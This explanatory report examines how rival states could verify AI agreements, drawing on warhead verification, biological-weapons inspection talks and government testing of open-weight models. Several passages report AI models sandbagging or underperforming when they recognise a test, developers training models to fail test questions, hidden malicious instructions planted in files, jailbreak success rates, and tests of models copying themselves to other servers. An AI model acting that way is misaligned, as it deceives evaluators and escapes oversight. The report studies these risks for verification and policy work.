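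A partial remedy is to build several identical machines and choose one at random. With ten machines, the inspector picks one for the measurement, leaves it with the host afterwards, and takes the other nine apart. If the host rigged one machine, there is a 10% chance that the inspector picks it for the measurement. If the host rigged all ten, the inspector will find the tampering if it is visible, but a flaw buried in a chip might not be. For this reason, Princeton researchers later built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor with only about 3,500 transistors. It is simple enough to examine, and its makers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later.

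### A warhead check that never records the secret

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify warheads without ever recording the secret information. Their idea borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, mathematical procedures that convince someone a statement is true without revealing anything else.

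The method compares a warhead with a reference warhead that the inspector believes is genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to a row of detectors behind it. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the bubble counts form a crude image of its interior, similar to an X-ray. The host must not reveal this image.

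Before the inspection, the host therefore adds bubbles to each detector in private. The two sides have agreed on a total, say 1,200 bubbles, which is what the beam would produce with nothing in its way. For each detector, the host works out how many bubbles a true warhead will add and preloads the rest. With three detectors and invented numbers, the result looks like this:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
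|---|---|---|---|
| Preloaded in secret | 900 | 500 | 700 |
| Added by a true warhead | 300 | 700 | 500 |
| Total for a true warhead | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Added by a fake with material missing from its core | 300 | 850 | 500 |
| Total for the fake | 1,200 | 1,350 | 1,200 |

The inspector sees only the totals. A true warhead gives a total of 1,200 everywhere, which is the same total an empty room would give and one the inspector knew in advance. The fake gives totals above 1,200 in the middle.

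The random variation between tests must not reveal the secret counts either. Neutron counts fluctuate by about the square root of their average. If the host preloaded exactly 900 bubbles in the left detector and exactly 500 in the middle one, repeated tests would vary by about 17 on the left (the square root of 300) and about 26 in the middle (the square root of 700). With enough tests, an inspector could calculate the secret counts from that variation. The host prevents this by using a neutron beam to create the preload, so that it fluctuates too. The total at every detector then varies by about 35, the square root of 1,200.

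The host could cheat by presenting a fake with a preload made to match it, here 900, 350 and 700, and the totals would again be flat. To prevent this, the host has to prepare one set of detectors for the reference warhead and another for the warhead under test, and the inspector decides at the last moment which set goes with which. This doesn't affect an honest host, because the two sets are equivalent. If the host is cheating, there is a 50% chance that the inspector swaps the sets, and the middle detector then reads 1,350 for the fake and 1,050 for the reference. The chance of escaping detection in five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

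*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a small version built at Princeton. A pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a hood stood in for the warhead, with seven detectors behind it. The researchers repeated each measurement ten times and added the results, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. The matching object gave a flat result within the expected noise. They then tried four fakes. Reversing the pattern, adding a steel cube and removing one each produced a deviation that chance could not plausibly explain.

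The fourth fake, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was harder to tell from a genuine object. A genuine object would produce a result that uneven about 1.3% of the time, so whether the fake failed would depend on the threshold the two sides had agreed on. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter test or more repetitions for differences this small. Their experiment used no nuclear material and only one angle and one neutron energy. A real inspection would need more angles and energies.

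They also calculate what happens when a host cheats on a larger scale. Suppose the host presents one genuine reference and nine fakes, with nine matching false preloads. The inspector hands out the ten preloads at random, and the trick works cleanly only if the genuine preload happens to land on the genuine warhead, which has a 1 in 10 chance. If mismatched items slip through 10% of the time by luck, the host's overall chance of escaping is:

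0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

A second independent round with a new assignment would reduce this to about 4%. A cheater also risks revealing its own secrets, because a mismatch makes part of the hidden pattern visible on the detectors. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* proposes another check that physically scrambles the measurement, again without electronics or software.

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, praised parts of this method but found serious gaps. They liked the inspector's last-minute choice most, and noted that it would strengthen other methods too. Their main objection is that the test shows only that objects are alike. If the reference is false, every item could match it and still be an empty container. Inspectors could take the reference from a deployed missile, which is unlikely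 to carry a dummy, but they would then have to guard it between inspections for years.

The Sandia team also worried about honest mistakes. If the beam failed to switch on, the detectors would show the preload unchanged, and the inspector could subtract it from 1,200 to get the full image of the warhead. Small misalignments could gradually leak the warhead's outline over many inspections. Repeating the test makes the mathematical proof more convincing, but each measurement may take hours. Philippe and colleagues include independent monitoring of the beam, which would detect a beam failure but couldn't stop the inspector from recovering the image.

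### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. Negotiators in Geneva worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol to add some. Under the final draft, states would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. International staff would have made a limited number of visits to randomly chosen declared sites, where the host would have made the final decision on access. They could also have investigated a suspected violation if a majority of the protocol's governing council agreed.

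In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention and said that no amendment could make it acceptable. The American delegation argued that inspections would endanger trade secrets and biodefence work, and would be unlikely to catch a country determined to cheat. The talks required consensus, so the rejection ended them, and the convention still has no inspectors.

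Drug companies had a specific commercial reason to object to visits. A company's most valuable secret may be a microbe it has bred or engineered to produce a medicine in large quantities. A visitor who carries away a few cells on a swab can grow more and so obtain the production strain. Chemical samples don't multiply, which is one reason the pharmaceutical industry was more hostile to visits than the chemical industry had been.

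The protocol's defenders replied that the text already dealt with this by letting a host refuse sampling, cover equipment and keep visitors out of a room during a random visit. Several governments had run trial visits at biological plants in the 1990s and judged that visits could provide useful information without revealing secrets. American drug factories also routinely admitted inspectors, though these answered to the company's own government.

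The defenders said nobody had promised that inspections would catch every cheat. A country hiding a weapons programme inside a declared vaccine plant would have had to worry about a visit and keep a consistent cover story, which costs money and involves more people. They also resented the United States complaining of weak inspections after it had spent years negotiating to limit them.

These replies answer the commercial objection fairly well but answer the objection about detection less well. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can sterilise it within hours. The two American complaints were compatible because an inspection can reveal too many secrets and still catch too few violations, a problem that Coe and Vaynman's theory describes.

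A few weeks later, in September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed work that bore on the defence objection. The CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do it. Officials called the work defensive and legal. The protocol's supporters thought that at least some of it came uncomfortably close to what the convention bans, and that secrecy had shielded it from the scrutiny a treaty should bring. Both may be right, because a project can be lawful and still look terrible to a foreign inspector. That gives a government a reason to hide the project even when it has broken no promise.

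### Does any of this carry over to AI?

Policymakers often discuss an "IAEA for AI", and critics often dismiss the idea because the technologies are so different. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) instead examines 24 nuclear inspection tools one at a time and finds that some could be adapted more easily than others. A shared database of public information could start soon, without any government's consent. Nuclear plants must list all their nuclear material, and data centres could similarly list their hardware, but Krawec rates this as having low feasibility for now because no international body can demand such a list. The list would also cover only chips and servers, which people can count, and there is no comparable way to count copies of a file.

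The most serious difference is that a model can be copied. Chemical inspectors can wipe a wall or sample the soil because nerve agents leave residues that are hard to remove completely. A deleted copy of a model's weights can leave no trace outside the computer that held it, and the owner can destroy the drive. The chemical treaty also exempts people and their private cars from searches as they leave a site. That exemption is reasonable when inspectors are looking for an industrial plant, but a person could carry a model out on a portable drive. Biology is a closer comparison because a stolen microbe also reproduces, but keeping a stolen strain alive and using it takes more skill than running a stolen file.

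How quickly a developer can move or change a model matters almost as much. A country hosting a chemical weapons inspection has up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. In that time, a developer could send the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example over an ordinary one-gigabit connection more than 20 times. It could also replace the model on its servers in minutes, and change it again after the inspectors left. A warhead remains the same object after it passes inspection, but an AI evaluation result applies only to the exact version tested, so inspectors need a way to tell when that version has changed.

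Some of the permitted protections would also defeat the purpose of an AI inspection. Logging off the computers is a sensible way to protect a chemical company's files, but an AI company's computers hold the model weights and training data being inspected.

Private ownership need not prevent inspection. Private companies own most of the chemical plants that the OPCW visits, and the treaty allows for constitutional limits on searches of private property. The biological case suggests that companies resist most when an inspector could leave with the whole product, as someone with a copy of a model's weights could. AI developers will probably resist inspection more like drug companies than chemical companies, and their governments may listen to them.

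A digital file is easier to check against a reference than a warhead is. The neutron test shows only that two warheads' bubble counts differ by no more than chance would explain, which doesn't prove the warheads are identical. For digital files, inspectors can use a commitment, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit, to tell whether two files are identical. They would not need to guard a reference model for years, because they could keep the fingerprint in a notebook and check the file against it later.

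Someone with the same program and data can also repeat a developer's calculation to check the reported result. On AI chips, the results may match very closely but not exactly, because computers round their results and the order of operations affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three digits adds 100 and 0.4 and gets 100, then adds another 0.4 and still has 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 101. Chips that work on thousands of sums at once may finish them in a different order each time. Engineers can fix the order, which usually slows the chips, or agree on how much difference to tolerate. Repeating a test on a model costs far less than another session with a warhead and a neutron beam, so the repetition that troubled the Sandia specialists is much less of a problem.

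The inspector can also be a program. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a person who has examined a weapon will remember it, while both sides can read a program's code in advance and confirm that it reports only the agreed answer. This improves on secrecy agreements that expire after five years.

But the code has to run on a machine, which raises the old dispute over the information barrier again. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, while Nvidia's Blackwell AI processor has 208 billion. Inspectors can't examine a chip like that part by part, and they can't avoid electronics as the bubble detector does, because the object under inspection is itself electronic. Harack thinks current hardware for protecting data during a calculation is probably good enough for commercial models, but warns against assuming that it would withstand a determined attempt by the United States or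 China to break it.

The Sandia objection about the empty container also applies. A matching fingerprint shows that a model is the one the developer submitted, and a repeated calculation shows that the developer described it honestly. Neither shows that the model is safe, or that it is the one the state relies on. To check safety, inspectors would still need to test particular attributes, and a host that knows the pass mark can prepare for it, as with the plutonium threshold. Undeclared models are even harder to check, because inspectors can't recompute a training run they don't know about. The chemical treaty allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, but its members have been unwilling to use them.

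## How can an inspection be limited to a narrow question?

Negotiators can limit an AI inspection to a narrow question before inspectors arrive. They write down one claim, work out the least evidence that would settle it, decide what form the answer will take, and list what the inspector will not receive. Under managed access, by contrast, the host shields its secrets room by room after inspectors enter the site.

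### Start with the claim

A usable claim names an object, a measurement, a limit and a date, such as "The model file with this fingerprint scored below 40 out of 100 on the agreed hacking test on 3 March." No test would settle a claim like "Our AI is safe" or a promise about intentions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, sets aside agreements about what states believe or intend because another state could not observe a breach.

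The claim "No laboratory in our country has a model that scores above 40" is much harder to check, because it covers undeclared models. Inspectors usually start from declared objects and look separately for omissions. Tracking computing power helps with that search because a country has a limited number of chips, and the more of them it can account for, the fewer it has left for secret work.

Amodo (2026), in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, gives three examples of checkable claims: that certain chips only run models and do not train them, that the model on those chips is one that passed agreed tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo, a hardware firm building a pilot system for such checks, does not treat this list as final and asks governments and companies which claims matter most to them. Only the second claim bears directly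 on whether a model is dangerous, and only to the extent that the agreed tests can detect danger.

For the hacking claim, the inspector needs to know that the developer submitted the right model, that the computer ran the agreed test, and whether the score was above or below 40. The inspector does not need the weights, the training data or the model's answers, as long as it trusts whoever marked the answers. The least evidence needed therefore depends on how much the two sides trust each other, and rivals will need more evidence than allies.

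An exact score shows a rival how strong the model is, while a yes-or-no answer about whether the score exceeds a limit reveals much less. But an inspector who can keep moving the limit can work out the score by asking whether it is above 50, then above 75 or 25, and so on. Seven such answers identify any whole-number score from 0 to 100, because they can distinguish 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possibilities. An agreement should therefore fix both the limit and the number of tests. Score bands, such as low, medium and high, give the inspector more warning that a model is approaching the limit, but they also reveal more than a yes or no.

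Amodo would exclude weights, training data, customer data, evaluation questions and details of unrelated infrastructure. Even when the claim is narrow, listing these exclusions stops a later official from arguing that some further document is "relevant".

### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the general idea behind this way of drafting. Under structured transparency, the parties decide in advance who may learn what, when they may learn it and what they may do with it, then build a system that enforces the decision. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog lets security staff learn whether a suitcase contains explosives without revealing its other contents.

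Limiting an inspection to a narrow question is difficult for three reasons. Whoever receives information can usually copy it and use it for something else. Useful facts also come bundled with others. A barman checking a driving licence needs only the customer's age but also sees the name and address, and he would not trust a birth date cut out of the card. Finally, a trusted third party can look at everything and pass on one fact, but then somebody has to watch the third party.

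Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five parts, which apply neatly to a test of an AI model:

- The evaluator does not see the weights, and the developer does not see the questions (input privacy).
- Nobody can work out the weights or the questions from the result (output privacy).
- The evaluator can confirm that it is testing the right model (input verification).
- Both sides can confirm that the computer ran the agreed test (output verification).
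- Neither side can change the arrangement alone (flow governance).

The privacy conditions conflict with the verification conditions because the easiest way to confirm something is to look at it. Trask and colleagues think cryptography and similar tools can reduce the conflict, though they accept that nobody can truly solve the copying problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* goes further and suggests that there might be no tradeoff between transparency and security if a check reveals only whether a country complied. That is too hopeful for AI, because compliance can be sensitive information. For example, a rival's intelligence service would value learning that a country's best model had exceeded a limit on hacking ability.

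### What narrowness costs in reliability

An agreement can cover one named model or every model above some threshold. Testing one named model reveals the least information, but Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness". A developer keeps many models, including research versions and versions for particular customers, so an accurate audit of the safest one can still mislead. The same weights can also become more dangerous when the developer adds a tool or loosens a filter. Covering every model above a threshold reduces these risks, but the state must then list its unreleased models, which it may strongly want to hide. Tying the claim being checked to a model's release is a reasonable compromise, because outsiders can see when a company releases one.

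Choosing where to run the test raises a similar difficulty, because testing on the host's own computers protects the weights best but also gives the host the most chances to cheat. The Open Skies Treaty, which allows members to fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory, offers a partial model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes how the observed country may check beforehand that the plane carries only the agreed sensors, with a fixed resolution, or may supply the plane itself. In an AI inspection, the inspectors could likewise bring test software, and the host could read the code before running it.

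Foreign inspectors have the most reason both to inspect thoroughly and to spy. A neutral body has less reason to do either, but it would need to recruit scarce specialists, and its files would attract both countries' spies. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might one day run the evaluation and reveal only the result, though this depends on favourable advances in the technology.

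The least intrusive option is for each government to test its own companies' models with a jointly agreed test and share only the result. China and the United States have both started work on parts of this approach. Chinese authorities began building a state-led safety benchmark in July 2026, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has drafted best practices for automated tests (NIST, 2026).

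A home evaluator works for the government whose promise it is checking, so it could warn the developer about the questions or mark generously. As a safeguard, both evaluators could run the test on the same open-weight model and compare results. If the results differed by more than chance would explain, at least one evaluator would be running the test wrongly. This would catch incompetence, but not an evaluator that tested the shared model properly and cheated when testing its own country's model.

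Whoever writes the questions has a good deal of power. Dong expects the origin of test data to remain contentious even if the verification technology works. If the inspecting state writes the questions alone, the host cannot prepare for them, but it also cannot be sure that they stay within the agreed subject. If the two sides write them together, the host can train its model to fail them. To reduce that risk, they could write a large pool of questions and draw from it at random at the last moment. If a developer had trained its model to fail 100 questions in a pool of 2,000, a random draw of 200 would include about ten of them, lowering the score by at most about five percentage points. The pool offers much less protection if the developer trains the model to do badly at the whole subject.

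Inspectors will want to keep test transcripts to reanalyse later with better methods. The host will object that transcripts could help train a rival model, and that some might help build a weapon. A workable arrangement is to seal the records at the test site and give the inspectors only a digital fingerprint of them, so that nobody can alter the records unnoticed before a dispute. The inspectors then cannot go back to look for things they missed, unless the agreement lets them reopen old records.

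Disputes are certain, so the agreement has to define in advance how to treat an unfinished or refused test. Brundage and colleagues want quick mediation when a company thinks an auditor's request goes too far, and want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without good reason. Without such a rule, a state that expected to fail would refuse the test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance but leaves enforcement to states, mainly by reporting to the United Nations Security Council. Separating the two jobs protects inspectors from pressure to soften a finding. But the United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions, so referring either country to the Council would achieve little.

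### How sure does the inspector need to be?

Answering a narrow question can still require a lot of evidence. Under Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels, an auditor who takes less on trust needs more access.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, black-box access and a few documents | Three weeks of tests found no reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment |
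| 2: moderate | Months, grey-box access, internal records and interviews | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rule | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years, white-box access to all models, training data and computing records | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment |
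| 4: very high | Continuous access, surprise visits and physical tests of hardware | The company kept to limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that no expert has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues call the fourth level "treaty-grade" and think that checking cooperation between the United States and China might require it. In January 2026, they guessed that audits at this level could be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They estimate that an audit at either of the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year, which a government could easily afford. The access required is a bigger obstacle, because auditors at the fourth level would see the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

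Brundage and colleagues want to judge a company's overall risk, which conflicts with Amodo's advice to define a few narrow claims and withhold everything else. They reasonably argue that inspectors can answer a narrow question about a model correctly and still misjudge the danger. But a government is unlikely to give a rival the access needed to judge overall risk. States could instead borrow methods from the fourth level, such as tamper-evident records, and apply them to one claim at a time. They would then have to say openly how much the claim leaves out.

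### Which tests can rivals share?

In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) consider what American and Chinese experts can safely discuss in unofficial talks. They worry that participants could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous AI, or accidentally reveal what their country's AI can do. They judge it fairly safe to discuss standards for auditors, lessons from regulation and "red lines" that no developer should cross.

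Guest and Williams consider tests of offensive abilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons, risky to share because testers use special prompts and fine-tuning to bring out the ability, and a rival could use the same techniques to build a weapon. They consider tests of evasive abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to another server, safer to share because it is hard to see how a country would attack another with an AI it cannot control. They concede that these tests might still help a rival build better AI agents.

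Even naming a test can reveal information about a model. If a developer says it has started testing for a certain ability, others may infer that its newest model has that ability. An agreement could reduce this risk by setting the same list of tests for both countries from the start, regardless of what their current models can do.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* concludes that rivals can work together more easily on verification methods and written protocols than on evaluations or shared infrastructure. One danger is that a partner could hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool. Publishing the code and paying people to find flaws would make that harder.

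The most developed example of governments testing AI together comes from a network of official institutes. Its ten members include Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China (UK AISI, 2026). The network has published three joint exercises. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report on the third, which tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. They were more interested in how to run such tests than in the results for particular models. The fraud and leakage tests used one closed and one open-weight model as agents, identified only as Model A and Model B. Testers judged what the agents wrote and did, which did not require giving the other members access to the closed model's weights.

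The exercise shows how much judgement goes into a yes-or-no answer. In one kind of task, the user asks for something harmless, but a file contains a hidden malicious instruction. The agent fails if it obeys the instruction or refuses the harmless request. A state that cared only about danger would count that refusal as a pass. The institutes also needed a "not applicable" label for technical failures, and measured how often two AI judges disagreed with human judges. Rival states would need to agree on these scoring questions before seeing any results.

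*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines who did what in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but neither Kenya nor Canada appears to have run a model in any of them. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya's staff were well placed to check the Kiswahili judgments. The study relies on public documents, so it cannot establish whether members chose these roles. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models, lead part of the work and be free to publish. Friendly institutes can manage without these conditions, but two rivals probably could not, because neither would trust results from a system that only the other controlled.

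### A clause on biological weapons

Biological weapons are a hard case by Guest and Williams's standard, but the United States and China both fear that terrorists will use them. NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), from an American nonprofit and a Chinese arms-control association, calls for cooperation to stop non-state groups from misusing biology. Suppose the two governments agree that no company may release a model that gives more than a set level of help with biological weapons.

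They first have to define "help". A knowledge test would be easy to run, but leading models already score about 52% on one virology test where human experts score about 22%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). A limit at expert level would therefore block those models. The same paper finds that models' effect on people's ability to carry out the whole process is low and uncertain. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) summarises the general criteria in developers' own safety rules, which are whether a model gives non-experts enough expert-level instruction to produce and use a weapon reliably, and whether the improvement is both statistically significant and large. The draft below adapts these criteria, using invented numbers.

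| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Neither government will let a company release a model until the home evaluator has shown that it raises non-experts' average score in the agreed trial by less than 15 points out of 100. |
| Evidence | The evaluator divides 120 non-experts into two equal groups by lot. All plan laboratory tasks that use harmless microbes but call for similar skills. One group has the model, in a version that does not refuse. The other has reference works and no AI. Specialists grade the plans without knowing who had the model. |
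| Output | "Cleared" or "not cleared", with the model's fingerprint. An inconclusive trial counts as "not cleared". |
| Exclusions | Weights, training data, scores, participants' plans, conversations with the model, prompting methods, and any model that no company has asked to release. |
| Dispute | Either government may demand one repeat with new participants, new tasks and observers from both sides. The evaluator combines the results of both trials. If the governments still disagree, a panel of three specialists, one from each country and one neutral, reads the sealed records on site. It reports only whether the evaluator followed the rules. If the host refuses entry, the model is "not cleared". |

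The number of participants matters because people's scores vary. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 20 points, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 60 is about:

1.96 × 20 × √(2/60) ≈ 7 points

If the group with the model scores six points higher, the true effect plausibly lies between −1 and 13 points. That whole range is below the limit, so the evaluator clears the model. With ten people in each group, the margin would be about 18 points, and the same result would be consistent with a true effect anywhere from −12 to 24 points. The evaluator could not clear the model in that case, because the range extends above the limit.

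Real trials can be too small for such a rule. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether the new model Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did. Because the sample was small and included an outlier, the developers said they could conclude only that neither model offered material help. Even this seems too confident, since a trial too small to detect a difference usually can't rule one out.

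The Beam trial also raises the question of what to compare a model with. The draft compares every model with no AI at all. A developer reasonably wants to know what its release would add to models already available, but a treaty limit based on that comparison would let the total help from AI keep rising. If five models in a row each added ten points to the one before, all five would pass a 15-point limit, and the last would give 50 points more help than the starting point.

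Any single limit is somewhat arbitrary. SecureBio, in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, expects dangerous biological ability to emerge along a spectrum. A model that adds 14 points is not much safer than one that adds 16. A middle band of scores, in which companies could release a model only to vetted users, would better match this gradual rise in danger but reveal more about the model to the other state.

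### Where each side would object

An official in the inspecting state would first ask whether the model was trying to do well. The model might recognise the trial and underperform, or its developer might have trained it to do so. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that Claude Opus 4.6's results may have dipped because the model recognised that it was being tested. The text could require the evaluator to fine-tune the model on some correct answers before the trial. This method worked best in the British sandbagging experiment, though not perfectly.

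The official might also suspect the home evaluator of recruiting participants who would do badly whatever help they got. A third group could use an open-weight model whose effect both countries had already measured. If that group improved much less than expected, the trial would not count. NTI and Concordia AI have set up a working group on the related question of when biological test results are comparable across countries.

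The company might then release a different model from the one tested. If it publishes the weights, anyone can compare their fingerprint with the one in the test result. For a closed model, the evaluator would need a way to confirm which model the company's servers are running.

A more basic gap is that the clause does not cover unreleased models. A government could build a model that designs biological weapons, keep it for its own laboratories and still fully comply. The clause guards against terrorists and careless companies, so the inspecting state would need some other assurance about its rival's weapons programme.

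The inspected state would worry about what a "not cleared" result reveals. Using the same words for a dangerous model and an inconclusive trial makes it harder to tell which one occurred. Keeping applications secret and reporting only clearances would also help. But if a company has announced a model and then misses the release date, people will guess that it wasn't cleared.

It might also fear that the rival would dispute every result to delay its companies. The agreement could allow each side two disputes a year, though a cheat could then wait until the other side had used them up. Repeats also need a limit for the opposite reason. A model exactly at the 15-point limit has about a 2.5% chance of clearing any one trial by luck. If its developer could try 20 times and count only the best result, the chance would rise to:

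1 − 0.975<sup>20</sup> ≈ 40%

The draft requires the results to be combined, which removes most of this advantage. The text should treat a slightly altered model as the same model, because otherwise the developer could start again with each new version.

The requirement to test a version that does not refuse would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. A country whose companies keep their weights private would call this unfair, because those companies' customers never get such a version. A country whose companies publish weights would reply that users can remove an open model's refusals, so any concession for closed models would put its own companies at a disadvantage. The text could let a closed model above the limit go on sale if its safeguards survived a long, skilled attack, and withdraw the clearance if the weights leaked. But the inspecting state would have to trust the home evaluator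 about a second test, and the leaked model would already be in circulation by the time anyone withdrew the clearance.

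## What can be checked from outside, without the other state's help?

A government that suspects a rival of hiding an AI model can photograph data centres, estimate how many chips the rival owns, recruit spies, and download any models the rival's companies publish. It needs no agreement to do this, so it can start before negotiations and continue if they fail. These methods give a fair idea of how much AI work a country could be doing, but they rarely reveal what the work is for.

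### Buildings, electricity and chips

Large data centres are hard to hide. If each AI chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a site with 100,000 chips draws 150 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. The site needs a substation, high-voltage lines and rows of cooling equipment, and commercial satellites can photograph their construction month by month. Almost all the electricity ends up as heat, so an infrared image can indicate whether a finished hall is running.

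A satellite image can't show what the chips in a building are calculating. They could be training a hacking model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather, and a bitcoin mine has similar power lines and fans. Analysts who estimate the number of chips from the cooling equipment may overcount, because owners often install cooling for chips that arrive later. To hide a smaller site, a state can put it inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues) treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger checks.

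Electricity use can provide a little more evidence of what a site's chips are doing. A big training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks, while demand from customers usually falls when they sleep. Someone reading the site's meter might therefore be able to tell training from serving customers. But a foreign government seldom has the meter readings, and a site with its own gas turbines may not appear in grid statistics. The owner could also disguise a training run by fitting it around customer demand, or by running pointless calculations at quiet times.

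Sales figures, customs data and factory output give a rough count of the advanced AI chips in a whole country, because a few companies design most of these chips and depend on a small number of factories. The count includes some chips that are still in warehouses, and it leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. If a Chinese developer trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, the computing doesn't show up in an estimate for China. Foreign sales records will also become less useful as China makes more of its own chips.

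*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Oxford researchers, similarly argues that one state can on its own learn the broad outline of another's investment in chips and power, but cannot reliably tell what the computers are doing.

### Spies and whistleblowers

An intelligence service that reads a laboratory's messages may learn what a model is for and how it scored on internal tests, which satellites can't show. Other governments will find this evidence hard to check, because the service won't explain how it was obtained. The evidence can also be wrong, as American intelligence on Iraq's weapons was in 2002. AI adds a further problem, because a spy who breaks into a laboratory's network to check a promise is also well placed to copy the weights. The other state will therefore treat the break-in as theft, whatever its purpose.

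Whistleblowers sometimes reveal what governments have hidden for years. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's secret nuclear weapons plant. Israel then jailed him for 18 years, which shows why few people volunteer. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and suggest private channels for reporting narrowly defined violations. They add that nobody knows how well such programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

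The number of people matters a great deal. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 300 people, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

With 20 people, the chance is only 18%. The real chances are probably lower, because a state would choose loyal staff and watch them. AI agents also do a growing share of the work in AI laboratories, so a secret project may soon need far fewer people.

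### Testing models that anyone can download

When a company publishes a model's weights, foreign governments get white-box access without asking anyone. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI by NIST), has examined Chinese models this way since 2025.

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. CAISI had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The largest performance gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow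 malicious instructions, for example to send phishing emails in a simulation. When testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals, DeepSeek's model answered 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Later tests covered stronger models. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In its July 2026 *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

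| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (public): writing attacks on browser software | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (public): hacking challenges | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (private): rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
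| GPQA Diamond (public): science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The Chinese models nearly match the American ones on the public science questions but fall well behind on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, or the science test may have become too easy to separate good models, and evaluators can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone.

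GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how testers phrased the request. The model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks.

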